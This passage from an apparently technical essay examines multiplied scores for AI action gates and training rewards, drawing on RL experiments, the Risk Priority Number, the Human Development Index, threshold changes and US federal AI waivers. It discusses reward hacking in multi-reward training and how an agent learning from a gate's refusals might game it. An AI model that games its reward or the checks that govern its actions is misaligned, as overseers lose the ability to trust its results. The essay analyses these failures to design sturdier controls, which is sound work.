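A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer that also satisfies the second signal earns 1. This is still a product, but its second factor can't fall below 0.5, so only a wrong answer can reduce the reward to 0. The plain product rewards responses that are both correct and short, but the 4B model produced them more often with this formula, 33 percent of the time against 21 percent with the plain product.

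Someone must decide which signal in the formula should have the veto. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each signal alone and choose the one that changes the model least, because they expect shortcuts to cause large changes. The method selected correctness in every setting they tested. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good signal, and that their method assumes a single main goal.

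The two studies are easier to reconcile if we compare how often honest, correct solutions earned zero reward. In the puzzle experiment, they always earned something because the discriminator's probability stayed above zero. In the brevity experiment, most of them earned nothing. A product works well as a reward if its other factors can distinguish cheating from honest work, but badly if they give zeros to honest work that does not yet meet every requirement.

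### Weak learning signals under a product

As the supplier payment example showed, a product gains most from a rise in its weakest factor, so a model with one low score gets a clear training signal to improve it. A second low score removes most of that gain. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02, raising the weak factor by 0.1 adds 0.081 to the product. With scores of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.02, the same rise in either weak factor adds only 0.0018, so the model gets almost no signal about which one to improve first.

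Scores of 0 or 1 make this worse. Most of the 2026 experiments use GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a response has an even chance of meeting each of ten criteria, independently, and is rewarded only if it meets all ten. That happens once in 1,024 tries on average, so fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight would contain a rewarded response. With three criteria, about two thirds of the groups would contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses.

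In the medical experiment, when ProRubric put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses had identical rewards. Appropriateness was no worse, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with two to five groups of criteria.

Splitting a long conjunction into a few short ones is therefore one remedy, though it lets a high score in one group of conditions compensate for a low score in another. Another remedy is partial credit, which the formula from Li and colleagues gives only for correctness. Giving the easier signal a small weight is less reliable, because GRPO divides the reward differences within a group of responses by their typical size. If every response is wrong and some are short, a reward of 0.1 for being short has the same effect as a reward of 1.

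Taking logarithms, as Wang and colleagues do, makes the slope for each factor independent of the others. The slope of log p with respect to the raw score is 1 − p, so a factor at 0.02 gets a slope of 0.98 and a factor at 0.9 gets 0.1. Training therefore acts mostly on the weak factors, even when there are several. This works only for graded scores above zero.

Graded scores also generally carry more information than pass/fail scores. Fan and colleagues had a judge model based on Mistral-7B rate groups of responses and added up its scores. With the raw scores, 75 percent of the groups came out in exactly the right order. Rounding every score to a pass or a fail cut this to 31 percent, and they note that pass/fail scoring produces many ties. They tested only sums, but a product of pass/fail scores has just two possible values, so it would produce even more ties.

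Other remedies change the training data or the reward weights. Huang and colleagues discard prompts on which the starting model scores very low or very high, leaving those that are more useful for training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, keep a weighted sum but shift weight during training toward signals that lag, fluctuate or stop improving. They report better balance and performance than with fixed weights. However, a sum with shifting weights doesn't guarantee that a low score on one signal will veto the output at any given moment. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on, similar to the dependence multipliers in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*.

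### From training to a gate that only permits or refuses

The worst result for the product doesn't transfer directly to a gate that isn't used for training, because such a gate has no learning signal to lose. The product in the brevity experiment never rewarded a wrong answer, so a gate with the same rule would have refused all of the models' wrong guesses. Its mistakes would have been false refusals. About 31 percent of the responses from the smaller model trained on correctness alone were correct, but only 4 percent were both correct and short enough to pass.

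The same learning problem arises if an agent learns from the gate's verdicts. A bare refusal gives it as little guidance as a zero reward, and after many refusals it may settle on whatever happened to pass once. Naming the factor that failed would give the agent more guidance, but it would also make the gate easier to game.

Picking the best of many responses is the closest match to a gate, because an agent that can draft many versions of a proposal and see the score for each can submit the best one, even without training. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that capping each factor helps in that situation, and Coste and colleagues' result suggests that, when the number of drafts is very large, taking the minimum resists noisy scorers better than averaging does. But both studies select the top response from a batch, while a gate allows everything above θ, so their percentages are not estimates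 of how many bad actions a gate would allow.

Training can also make the shared errors discussed earlier more dangerous. If a developer trains an agent with the same scorers that the gate later uses, the agent will learn behaviors that those scorers overrate. Scorers with separate pretraining might detect some of these behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated one another's top choices, while those with separate pretraining gave the same responses significantly lower scores.

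## Multiplied scores in engineering and development statistics

Manufacturers and statisticians have multiplied scores for much longer than AI researchers have, and critics have examined two of their formulas in detail. The Risk Priority Number helps engineers decide which possible failures to fix first, and the Human Development Index ranks countries. Readers can learn from their history how a multiplied score behaves once people rely on it, but not how often an AI gate would make mistakes, which depends on the gate's own scorers and the actions it receives. Neither formula grants or refuses permission, and both are well known partly because of their faults, so they aren't a fair sample of multiplied scores.

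### Multiplying risks instead of merits

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The Risk Priority Number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, so it runs from 1 to 1,000. Companies often require corrective action when the RPN reaches a cutoff, such as 100.

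The product gate in earlier sections multiplies merits, so a low factor makes refusal more likely, whereas the RPN multiplies risks, so a low factor makes a failure look safer. A failure rated (10, 3, 3) scores 90 and needs no action, despite its maximum severity, while one rated (4, 5, 6) scores 120 and does. Of the 100 possible combinations with a severity of 10, 23 score below 100. One of them is (10, 9, 1), a catastrophic failure that happens very often but that the team feels sure of catching.

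Treating the scores as independent probabilities explains the difference. The product of the merits is then the chance that every condition holds, while the product of the risks is the chance that every condition fails. The supplier payment, with merits of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, has risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The chance that at least one condition fails is 0.757, but the chance that all three fail is only 0.007. A gate that refused payments only when the product of the risks reached 0.5 would allow this one. It would also allow a payment with no evidence and no way to get the money back if the agent's authority was perfect, because the product would be 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

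Multiplying probabilities is correct when harm requires every step to go wrong. A defect reaches a customer only if it occurs and nobody catches it, so we multiply the probabilities of those two events, then multiply by the severity of the harm to get the expected loss. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a similar formula, which multiplies the probability that an AI system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm.

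However, they don't multiply when they measure how automated a system is. They score who makes the decision, how hard it is for a person to override it and how slowly people detect failures, and they take the highest of the three scores because a high score on any one of them can lead to unchecked harm. They mention the product as an alternative and say that all three scores would have to be low for it to be low, but one low score would be enough. If a system decided alone and nobody could override it, but people detected its failures instantly, its scores would be 1, 1 and 0, so the maximum would be 1 and the product would be 0.

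### What went wrong with the Risk Priority Number

The RPN multiplies ordinal ratings rather than probabilities and costs, so it is not an expected loss, although it resembles one. A rating of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest calls multiplying such ratings "an invalid mathematical operation", and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* describes the method as "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

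The objection can change which failure a team fixes first. Suppose each extra point on any of the three scales doubles the risk. The failure rated (10, 3, 3) then has a risk proportional to 2¹⁶, and the one rated (4, 5, 6) has a risk proportional to 2¹⁵. The first is twice as serious, but the RPN ranks it lower. A 1-to-10 rating doesn't show whether its points stand for equal steps or doublings.

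Wheeler (2011), in a column for Quality Digest, points out that the 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values, spaced unevenly. The two highest are 1,000 and 900. Twenty-four combinations share the value 120, including (10, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 10), so a catastrophic failure can tie with a minor one that is hard to detect. A gate with continuous scores would avoid the gaps, but one that multiplied three grades from 1 to 5 could produce only 30 different products.

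Practitioners also complain that teams adjust their ratings to get under the cutoff. For example, lowering the occurrence rating of the (4, 5, 6) failure by one point reduces its RPN from 120 to 96. A product of risks is unusually easy to game this way. If a team falsely lowers one rating to 1, the RPN becomes the product of the other two, which is below 100 unless both are 10. One false rating could therefore get every combination except (10, 10, 10) under the cutoff. In a product of merits, by contrast, inflating one factor can't raise the product to θ if the other factors already multiply to less than θ.

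The arithmetic shows that teams could easily manipulate the risk priority number (RPN), but the evidence that they do is weak. It consists mostly of complaints and warnings, with no counts of changed ratings. A better test would compare the ratings that teams gave similar failures before and after their company introduced a cutoff.

#### A table in place of the product

In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German automotive association VDA published a handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority. A team still gives each failure the same three ratings, but looks up their combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority. According to *FMEA RPN calculator*, a page by the software vendor Sensemore, the table exists so that a high severity "cannot be multiplied away". The page is weak evidence of the two associations' reasons,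 but its explanation fits the arithmetic.

The table avoids the problem with ordinal ratings because it never treats them as quantities. It can also give severity more influence than the other two ratings, which a plain product can't do. But the priority still depends on all three ratings, so a very severe failure can get a low priority if it is unlikely enough. Two large industry bodies preferred the table to the product, but that doesn't show that companies using the table have had fewer failures.

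A gate could use a table too, if it had few factors and coarse grades. Three factors with five grades each need 125 entries, and a committee could review every one. Ten such factors would need almost 10 million entries, so the designers would have to choose a formula to fill in the table.

### Risk scores for AI agents

Some recent AI frameworks have returned to multiplying risks. One of them, VITAL, helps pharmaceutical companies decide how much testing, documentation and monitoring an AI agent needs. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, first rate the agent's autonomy, A, from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for changing its own decision logic over time. They then multiply:

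R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The multipliers for reversibility and transparency are 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher values for actions that are harder to undo or explain. The patient impact multiplier can take the same values, or 3 for direct patient care and safety-critical actions. A total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and anything above 35 is critical.

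One of the four worked examples is an agent that compares clinical trial designs. It has an autonomy of 9 because it weighs competing goals, such as statistical power against the burden on participants. Each of the three multipliers is 1.5, so the score is 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 30.4, which is very high.

No multiplier is below 1, so good reversibility or transparency can't reduce the score below the autonomy rating. But a low autonomy rating can keep the score low even when the risk is high. Suppose an agent summarizes patients' medication records for doctors. Its autonomy is 2, its output is easy to correct and explain, and its patient multiplier is 3. The score is 6, which is moderate, even though omitting an allergy from the summary could kill someone. Another of the worked examples, an agent that ranks possible trial sites and has no plausible effect on patients, scores slightly higher,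 at 6.9.

Burugupalli and colleagues guard against this with minimum risk categories. If the patient multiplier is 3, the agent is at least very high risk whatever its score, and it is critical if its autonomy is 7 or more. If the multiplier is 1.5, the agent is at least high risk. The medication agent therefore moves up two categories. They base the autonomy rating on both what an agent is supposed to do and what it could do if its controls failed, so a summarizer that could also edit the records would start with a higher rating.

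These minimum categories apply only to patient impact. An agent that makes pre-approved payments would have an autonomy score of 7, and its total would be 10.5 if the payments were hard to reverse but transparent and unrelated to patients. That is only slightly more than the 10.0 given in the worked examples to a research agent that can only read its source data and needs human approval at four points. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that companies could replace the patient multiplier with one for other consequences, such as errors in financial reporting, but those companies would also need a minimum category for the worst of those consequences.

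The categories are sensitive to the exact multipliers, which Burugupalli and colleagues describe as illustrative. When they tried a narrower range of values, three of the four worked examples fell by one category, and two of them swapped places in the ranking. They acknowledge that the factors may interact, since poor transparency probably matters more when an action is hard to reverse. They plan to test the framework over 12 to 18 months, partly by checking whether independent assessors put the same agent in the same category.

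A similar score for AI agents in banks has no such safeguard. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, multiply an agent's potential impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5). The product gets a weight of 0.6, and a capped score for the agent's tools gets a weight of 0.4. Suppose an agent can write directly to a trading system, which gives it an impact of 10, and its trades go through unless a person intervenes before a timeout, which gives it an autonomy of 2. With one irreversible tool, worth 5 points, its score is

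0.6 × (10 × 2) + 0.4 × 5 = 14.0

The middle tier starts at 15.2, so this agent falls into the lowest of three tiers. Agents in that tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs, while those in the top tier also need adversarial tests and much closer examination of their reasoning. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's example inventory, an agent that classifies documents is in the middle tier, with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3. They prove that a long list of tools can't by itself raise an agent above the lowest tier, but they don't add a rule to prevent low autonomy from making a high-impact agent look harmless.

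### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) multiplies merits, as a product gate does. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced it in 1990 to compare countries on more than income. It converts life expectancy, education and income into scores from 0 to 1. UNDP averaged the three until 2010, then switched to their geometric mean:

HDI = (life expectancy × education × income)^(1/3)

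UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* explains that the index switched from the average to the geometric mean because the average let a gain in one dimension fully offset a loss in another, however low the second already was. With the geometric mean, poor performance in any dimension directly affects the total. UNDP's *The Human Development Index (HDI)*, a guide to the new formula, adds that a 1 percent fall in any of the three scores now lowers the total by the same amount.

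Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's development research group, agreed that the three dimensions shouldn't be perfect substitutes but objected to UNDP's formula. His clearest example is Zimbabwe, whose 2010 HDI of 0.14 was the world's lowest. The next lowest was the Democratic Republic of the Congo's, at 0.24. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated how much Zimbabwe would have to change a single dimension to catch up.

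| Dimension | Zimbabwe in 2010 | Needed to reach 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 47 years | 154 years |
| Schooling (a combined measure) | 8.2 years | 41 years |
| Annual income per person | About $176 | $240 |

The HDI is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so raising it from 0.14 to 0.24, a factor of 1.7, requires the product to grow by a factor of 1.7³, or about 5. Higher life expectancy alone could not achieve this, because Zimbabwe already scores 0.43 on a scale that runs from 20 to 83.2 years, and the maximum score is 1. Higher income could, because the income scale is logarithmic and starts at $163. An income of $176 scores about 0.012, and another $64 is enough to multiply that score by five. A plain average of Zimbabwe's three scores would be about 0.32, more than twice its HDI.

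#### The value of a year of life

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, also calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI the same if its people lived one year less. With the 2010 scales, the amount for a small change is

income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life is therefore worth about 50 cents per person per year (Ravallion's figure is $0.51), compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would count as progress. If UNDP had kept averaging the scores, using the same scales, a year of life would be worth about 10 percent of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. Switching from averaging to multiplying lowers the value of a year wherever a country's income score is below its life expectancy score.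 Ravallion found that the switch lowered it in all but eight of 169 countries.

The opposite happened with education. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the journal version of this criticism, reports that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argues that the HDI measures what people are able to do and be, not how much their lives are worth, so the trade-offs aren't prices. In his view, the large differences between countries mean only that extra income adds little to people's capabilities in rich countries. He also denies that the change was unfair to Africa, whose average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old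 one.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replies that Rodríguez's position is inconsistent, because if trade-offs are irrelevant to the index, UNDP had no reason to reject the old formula for having the wrong ones. This is a fair point, and the economist Sudhir Anand calls Ravallion's criticism "compelling" in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018). The regional averages don't refute the criticism either, because a 1.8-point change for Africa as a whole is consistent with a very large change for Zimbabwe.

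To fix the trade-offs, Ravallion proposed a different index that still limits how far one dimension can make up for another. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this kind of index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. Someone who checks only a formula's rankings or only its trade-offs could therefore miss a problem with the other.

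Some of what Ravallion criticizes would be desirable in a gate. If a payment is almost certainly unauthorized, better evidence shouldn't make much difference to the verdict, just as longer lives made little difference to Zimbabwe's HDI. But this makes sense only if a score near zero means the condition has almost completely failed. Zimbabwe's income was very low, but its score was near zero because UNDP had set the minimum at $163.

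UNDP changed the minimum income to $100 in its next report, according to a copy of its technical note hosted by the education company BYJU'S (2018). With the other 2010 figures unchanged, this would raise Zimbabwe's HDI from 0.14 to about 0.27, while the average of the three scores would rise only from about 0.32 to 0.34.

UNDP warns that comparing Human Development Index (HDI) figures from different reports is misleading because the data and methods have changed. Zimbabwe's HDI was 0.14 in the figure published in 2010, and UNDP's *Human Development Report 2013* gives 0.397 for 2012, nearly three times as high. When UNDP recalculated the earlier years with the new method, Zimbabwe's HDI rose by only 8 percent between 1980 and 2012. A team that changes the scale of one of its gate's factors could likewise rescore past actions, so that it doesn't mistake the new scale for a change in the agent's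 behavior.

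## Changing thresholds and granting exceptions without losing accountability

A gate's threshold may need to change over time. If θ is a required probability, it should rise with the harm a false admission does, as the cost formula in an earlier section showed. The right value also depends on the scorers. If a new evidence scorer rates the same actions 10 percent lower than the old one, a threshold of 0.5 becomes as strict as 0.56 was. If new scorers rate all three factors 10 percent lower, it becomes as strict as 0.69 was.

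Some requirements cause too many refusals because of where they are applied. ClinGuard, a proposed system for checking AI agents that coordinate hospital care, approved none of 674 test transactions. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, attribute this partly to missing documents, including a screening form that patients need before they move to a nursing facility. Neither test dataset contained the form. Lowering a threshold would not have supplied the form, so it helps to find out why a gate refuses before changing its threshold.

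The people most eager to lower a threshold are usually those whose work it delays. They see every false refusal, while the harm from a false admission may fall on someone else months later. Small reductions also add up. If a team lowers θ by 5 percent each time a good payment narrowly fails, ten such changes take it from 0.5 to 0.30.

### How a lower θ loosens every factor

Suppose a company starts paying suppliers in a country where banks rarely return money. These payments score 0.97 for authority, 0.97 for evidence and 0.45 for reversibility, which gives a product of 0.42. The accounts team considers them safe and asks to lower θ from 0.5 to 0.4.

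That change lowers the floor for reversibility from 0.5 to 0.4, but also lowers the floors for authority and evidence by the same amount. The table compares this change with lowering only the reversibility cutoff in a gate that has a separate cutoff for each factor. All four actions have a product of 0.42.

| Authority, evidence, reversibility | Product, θ = 0.5 | Product, θ = 0.4 | Separate cutoffs, all 0.5 | Separate cutoffs, reversibility lowered to 0.4 |
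|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.45 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| 0.42, 1, 1 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1, 0.42, 1 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The team asked to admit the action in the first row, but the change would also admit the other three, including a payment that the agent probably has no authority to make. If the three factors were independent and uniformly distributed, the change would double the share of actions that the product gate admits, from 3.3 to 6.6 percent. With a separate cutoff for each factor, lowering just the one cutoff would raise the share from 12.5 to 15 percent.

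A narrower change to a product gate is to give reversibility an exponent of 0.76 and leave θ at 0.5. This lowers the floor for reversibility to 0.4 and keeps the other floors at 0.5, and the gate then allows only the first of the four actions. If such payments are rare, it is simpler to leave the formula alone and have a person approve each one as an exception.

### The steps of an accountable change

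Whichever route the company takes, someone should be able to find out later who loosened the rule, why, and what happened as a result. For the supplier payments, the process could work like this:

1. One named person owns θ and answers for its value.
2. The accounts team writes down which refusals it thinks are wrong and which other actions the change would let through.
3. Someone whose own work isn't held up by the refusals approves or rejects the request.
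4. The gate gives the new setting a version number and stores it with every verdict, next to the scores. Without that record, a payment allowed at 0.42 in March would look like a malfunction in June if θ had gone back to 0.5 by then. (The records in Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract serve a similar purpose.)
5. The change expires on a set date, so if nobody acts, the stricter value returns.
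6. Before that date, the owner checks what became of the payments that scored between 0.4 and 0.5.

The number of exceptions also needs a limit, because granting exceptions to a third of refusals in effect lowers the threshold. *From governance principles to conjunctive deployment rules* (2026) proposes five separate requirements for deploying an AI system. Nobody may override the two that are critical to safety. The other three allow overrides that meet four criteria, and three further safeguards limit how overrides accumulate. The paper also compares seven well-known governance frameworks and finds none that combines explicit thresholds, a ban on compensation and a full set of override rules. A single auditor did the coding and published it independently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

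### Letting users tighten but not loosen

KYA, short for "Know Your Agents", is open-source software that scores how risky an AI agent is and helps control what it may do. Several organizations, called tenants, can share one installation. The score adds up weights for features such as access to personal data, then applies multipliers for risky combinations, so a higher weight means stricter treatment. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a rule that lets a tenant raise a weight above the platform's default but not set it below. If the default for personal data is 12, a tenant can choose 30, but the software rejects any value under 12.

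Recommendations from outside, such as a software vendor's response to an attack on another customer, have to pass four checks. The software verifies the digital signature, checks that the recommendation hasn't expired, and confirms that it wouldn't loosen the tenant's rules. Finally, a person at the tenant must approve it, unless the tenant has listed that kind of change for automatic approval. Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could therefore make a tenant's agents refuse too much work, but couldn't make the gate allow actions it would otherwise refuse. Quadri also rules out adjusting the rules automatically after incidents, because one false alarm could then distort them unnoticed.

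Whether a tenant can undo its own tightening is less clear. Quadri describes a check against the platform default, which would let a tenant that had chosen 30 go back to 20, but he also states that a tenant's weights never decrease. The first rule could let a blocked team reverse a precaution its own organization had added, while the second would prevent a tenant from correcting a setting it had tightened too far by mistake.

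The platform's administrators can still lower the default for everyone, and the design's threat model doesn't cover a compromised administrator. Tenants can't loosen the rules themselves, so that decision falls to administrators, who may know little about a particular tenant's false refusals. The published demonstration shows that the software accepts or blocks six kinds of change as intended, but it doesn't test whether agents under tighter weights do less harm.

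A product gate could adopt the same rule by letting tenants raise θ or any exponent. No factor exceeds 1, so raising an exponent cannot raise the product. This works only if the exponents don't have to add up to 1. If they do, a tenant that raises the exponent for authority has to lower another factor's exponent, which loosens the gate for that other factor.

### Trying a change before it takes effect

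ClinGuard checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility, against a series of requirements and returns one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate to a person. Some checks depend on how confident the system is in its reading of a clinical note, with a starting threshold of 0.9. A hospital can loosen such a threshold after a trial, and Wu and colleagues set out how it should make adjustments.

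The system first runs in shadow mode, where it records its verdicts but carries out no actions. After a few hundred transactions, clinicians who didn't write the rules judge a sample that includes extra cases near the threshold. The owner of the rules then weighs unnecessary escalations against missed problems, picks a value and records the reasons. If staff later override the system too often, the threshold returns to shadow mode until clinicians have judged new cases. A new AI model or set of policies also restarts the process.

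Every proposed change is also replayed on stored transactions. Actions that only the new rule would block need a review, while actions that only the new rule would allow need approval from a named person. Some rules cannot be changed locally. For example, no hospital unit can decide that an unresolved uncertainty counts as approval.

For the supplier payments, a shadow trial would keep θ at 0.5 and record which refused payments a threshold of 0.4 would have allowed. Suppose 40 of 1,000 payments score between 0.4 and 0.5, and independent reviewers judge 36 of them good and four bad. Lowering θ to 0.4 would then prevent nine false refusals for every false admission it caused, which is worthwhile only if a bad payment does less harm than nine false refusals.

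A few hundred cases are enough to estimate how often a gate interrupts good work, but too few to rule out rare disasters. Even if 300 newly allowed actions all turned out well, the true rate of bad ones could be as high as 1 percent. Wu and colleagues call their number a working minimum that nobody has validated.

ClinGuard also addresses tampering with the records. Each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. An insider with enough access could still replace the whole chain and the software that checks it, so ClinGuard requires the hospital to send the latest code to an outside witness at regular intervals.

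The published tests measured ClinGuard's speed and its response to planted faults. ClinGuard caught 91.1 percent of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient data and 87.4 percent of 500 in data from real hospital records. The tests did not take place in live care or include a threshold adjustment. A trial planned at Duke Health would start each hospital unit in shadow mode, which could provide the first evidence on whether the procedure works.

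### Changing the approval rule under the old rule

Someone who can't get a change approved might try to change who has to approve it. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring any change to the approval rule to satisfy the rule in force when the change was proposed. In its example, a group has two members, A and B, and removing a member needs two approvals. If A proposes to remove B, A can't argue that one approval is enough because the group will soon have one member. The original membership and number of approvals still apply to the proposal.

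Similarly, if two people must approve any reduction in θ, both must approve a new rule that would require only one. This can cause deadlock. In the example, B has to consent to being removed, which may be impossible if B has left the company or is the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues leave emergencies and recovery to a separate set of rules, so an organization would have to agree on those rules before it needs them.

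In their design, a required policy is still required after it expires, so the system can't admit the action until a valid policy is in place. A gate should likewise handle an expired threshold by returning to the stricter value or refusing, never by acting as if there were no threshold.

Employees of a security company wrote the paper and tested parts of the design on 72 scenarios with two existing policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. The tests checked approvals against fixed lists of members and didn't establish that a real person had approved anything. A later review found that the gate could still admit a payment request after someone had removed a required field. The principle doesn't depend on this software, but the flaw shows that an ordinary programming mistake can make a sound approval rule fail.

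### Waivers in US federal agencies

The US government has a large-scale written exception process for AI. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 (2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. An agency that doesn't meet all of these requirements must stop using the system. These requirements therefore work like separate cutoffs, applied to whole systems instead of single actions.

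An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the requirements for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days with the justification and evidence, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none.

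This covers the named owner, the written reasons and much of the record-keeping, but the other safeguards are weaker. The memo doesn't make a waiver lapse automatically if the officer fails to certify it. The officer has to coordinate with colleagues but doesn't need anyone else's approval. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and could waive the monitoring requirement, which would remove the best source of evidence on whether the waiver was a mistake.

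Some agencies have added their own safeguards. The General Services Administration (GSA) sends waiver requests to a senior board as well as to its chief AI officer, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reports.

By contrast, a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that the officer can lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive does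 require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting duties should still apply to the practices that memo covers. Any department bans that go further than the memo would depend most on a single official.

#### Ways around a waiver

An agency can avoid the requirements without a waiver by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that some uses are high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

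Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and GSA, had complied. Others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system may be correct, but it resembles changing a factor's score to get past a gate. A count of waivers alone would therefore understate how often agencies avoid the requirements.

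Even that count is hard to obtain. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires federal agencies to provide information about their waivers. But when Langevin looked at four agencies, Homeland Security and GSA had not disclosed their existing waivers, and the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders said only that they expected none. Langevin also cites a 2023 study of earlier federal AI rules, which could verify fewer than 40 percent of the required actions and found that nearly half of agencies had not published their required lists of AI uses.

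These figures measure compliance with paperwork. To judge the waivers, researchers would need to know how many requests officers refused, how many waivers they later revoked, and whether the systems with waivers made more harmful mistakes than similar systems without them. The designs in the previous sections also lack evidence of this kind. They specify who may change a rule and what to record, but none has results from changes made in real use.

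### Confirmation by two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm each match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must verify and confirm the match separately before the organization using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this category, to December 2027 at the latest, so users of these systems need to check which date applies.

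The word "separately" matters because a second person adds little protection if they make the same mistakes as the first, as with a second automated check. Two people are more likely to make the same mistakes if they look at the same blurred image and both know what the system concluded. Similarly, the second approver of an exception to the gate is more likely to repeat an earlier mistake if they read only the requester's summary.

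Human approval also takes time. If a gate handles 10,000 actions a day and sends 3 percent of them to a person, at two minutes each, the reviews take ten hours of staff time a day, or twenty if two people must review each action. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Understaffed organizations may have to choose between granting fewer exceptions and reviewing them less carefully.

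### Objections from the user's side

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that gates for AI agents protect systems better than they protect people. They rely on reasoning and on research from other fields, and report no measurements of their own.

#### Calibrating a threshold for intent

A gate can check in advance whether a payment would stay within budget, and anyone can confirm afterward whether it did. But nobody can directly observe what the user intended, and Bhatia and Neuman conclude that designers have no ground truth for setting a threshold on intent. User feedback is a poor substitute, since people may accept a result they never asked for or blame the agent for bad luck.

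This is a good argument against calling intent "verified", but it doesn't make every threshold arbitrary. Authority, evidence and reversibility leave traces that a reviewer can check, such as whether the bank returned the money. Noisy feedback on intent can still be informative. If users report that 30 percent of actions with low intent scores were wrong, compared with 2 percent of those with high scores, the score is probably worth using, even though neither percentage is exact. ClinGuard has independent clinicians judge the cases and keeps their disagreements on record as a sign that a rule is unclear.

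Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting a pass or fail on the rules separately from an estimate of intent, and requiring a higher estimate for actions that are harder to reverse. That counts against including intent as a factor in the product. If an action scores 0.9 for authority, 0.55 for intent and 1 for everything else, the product is 0.495, so a gate with θ = 0.5 refuses it. The user can't tell from that refusal whether the agent lacked permission or misunderstood the request.

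#### Approval fatigue

A strict threshold sends more actions to a person, and people who see many prompts learn to approve them without reading. Bhatia and Neuman base this claim on studies of browser security warnings and of how the brain gets used to repeated warnings. The same plausibly happens with prompts from AI agents, but Bhatia and Neuman cite no data on agents.

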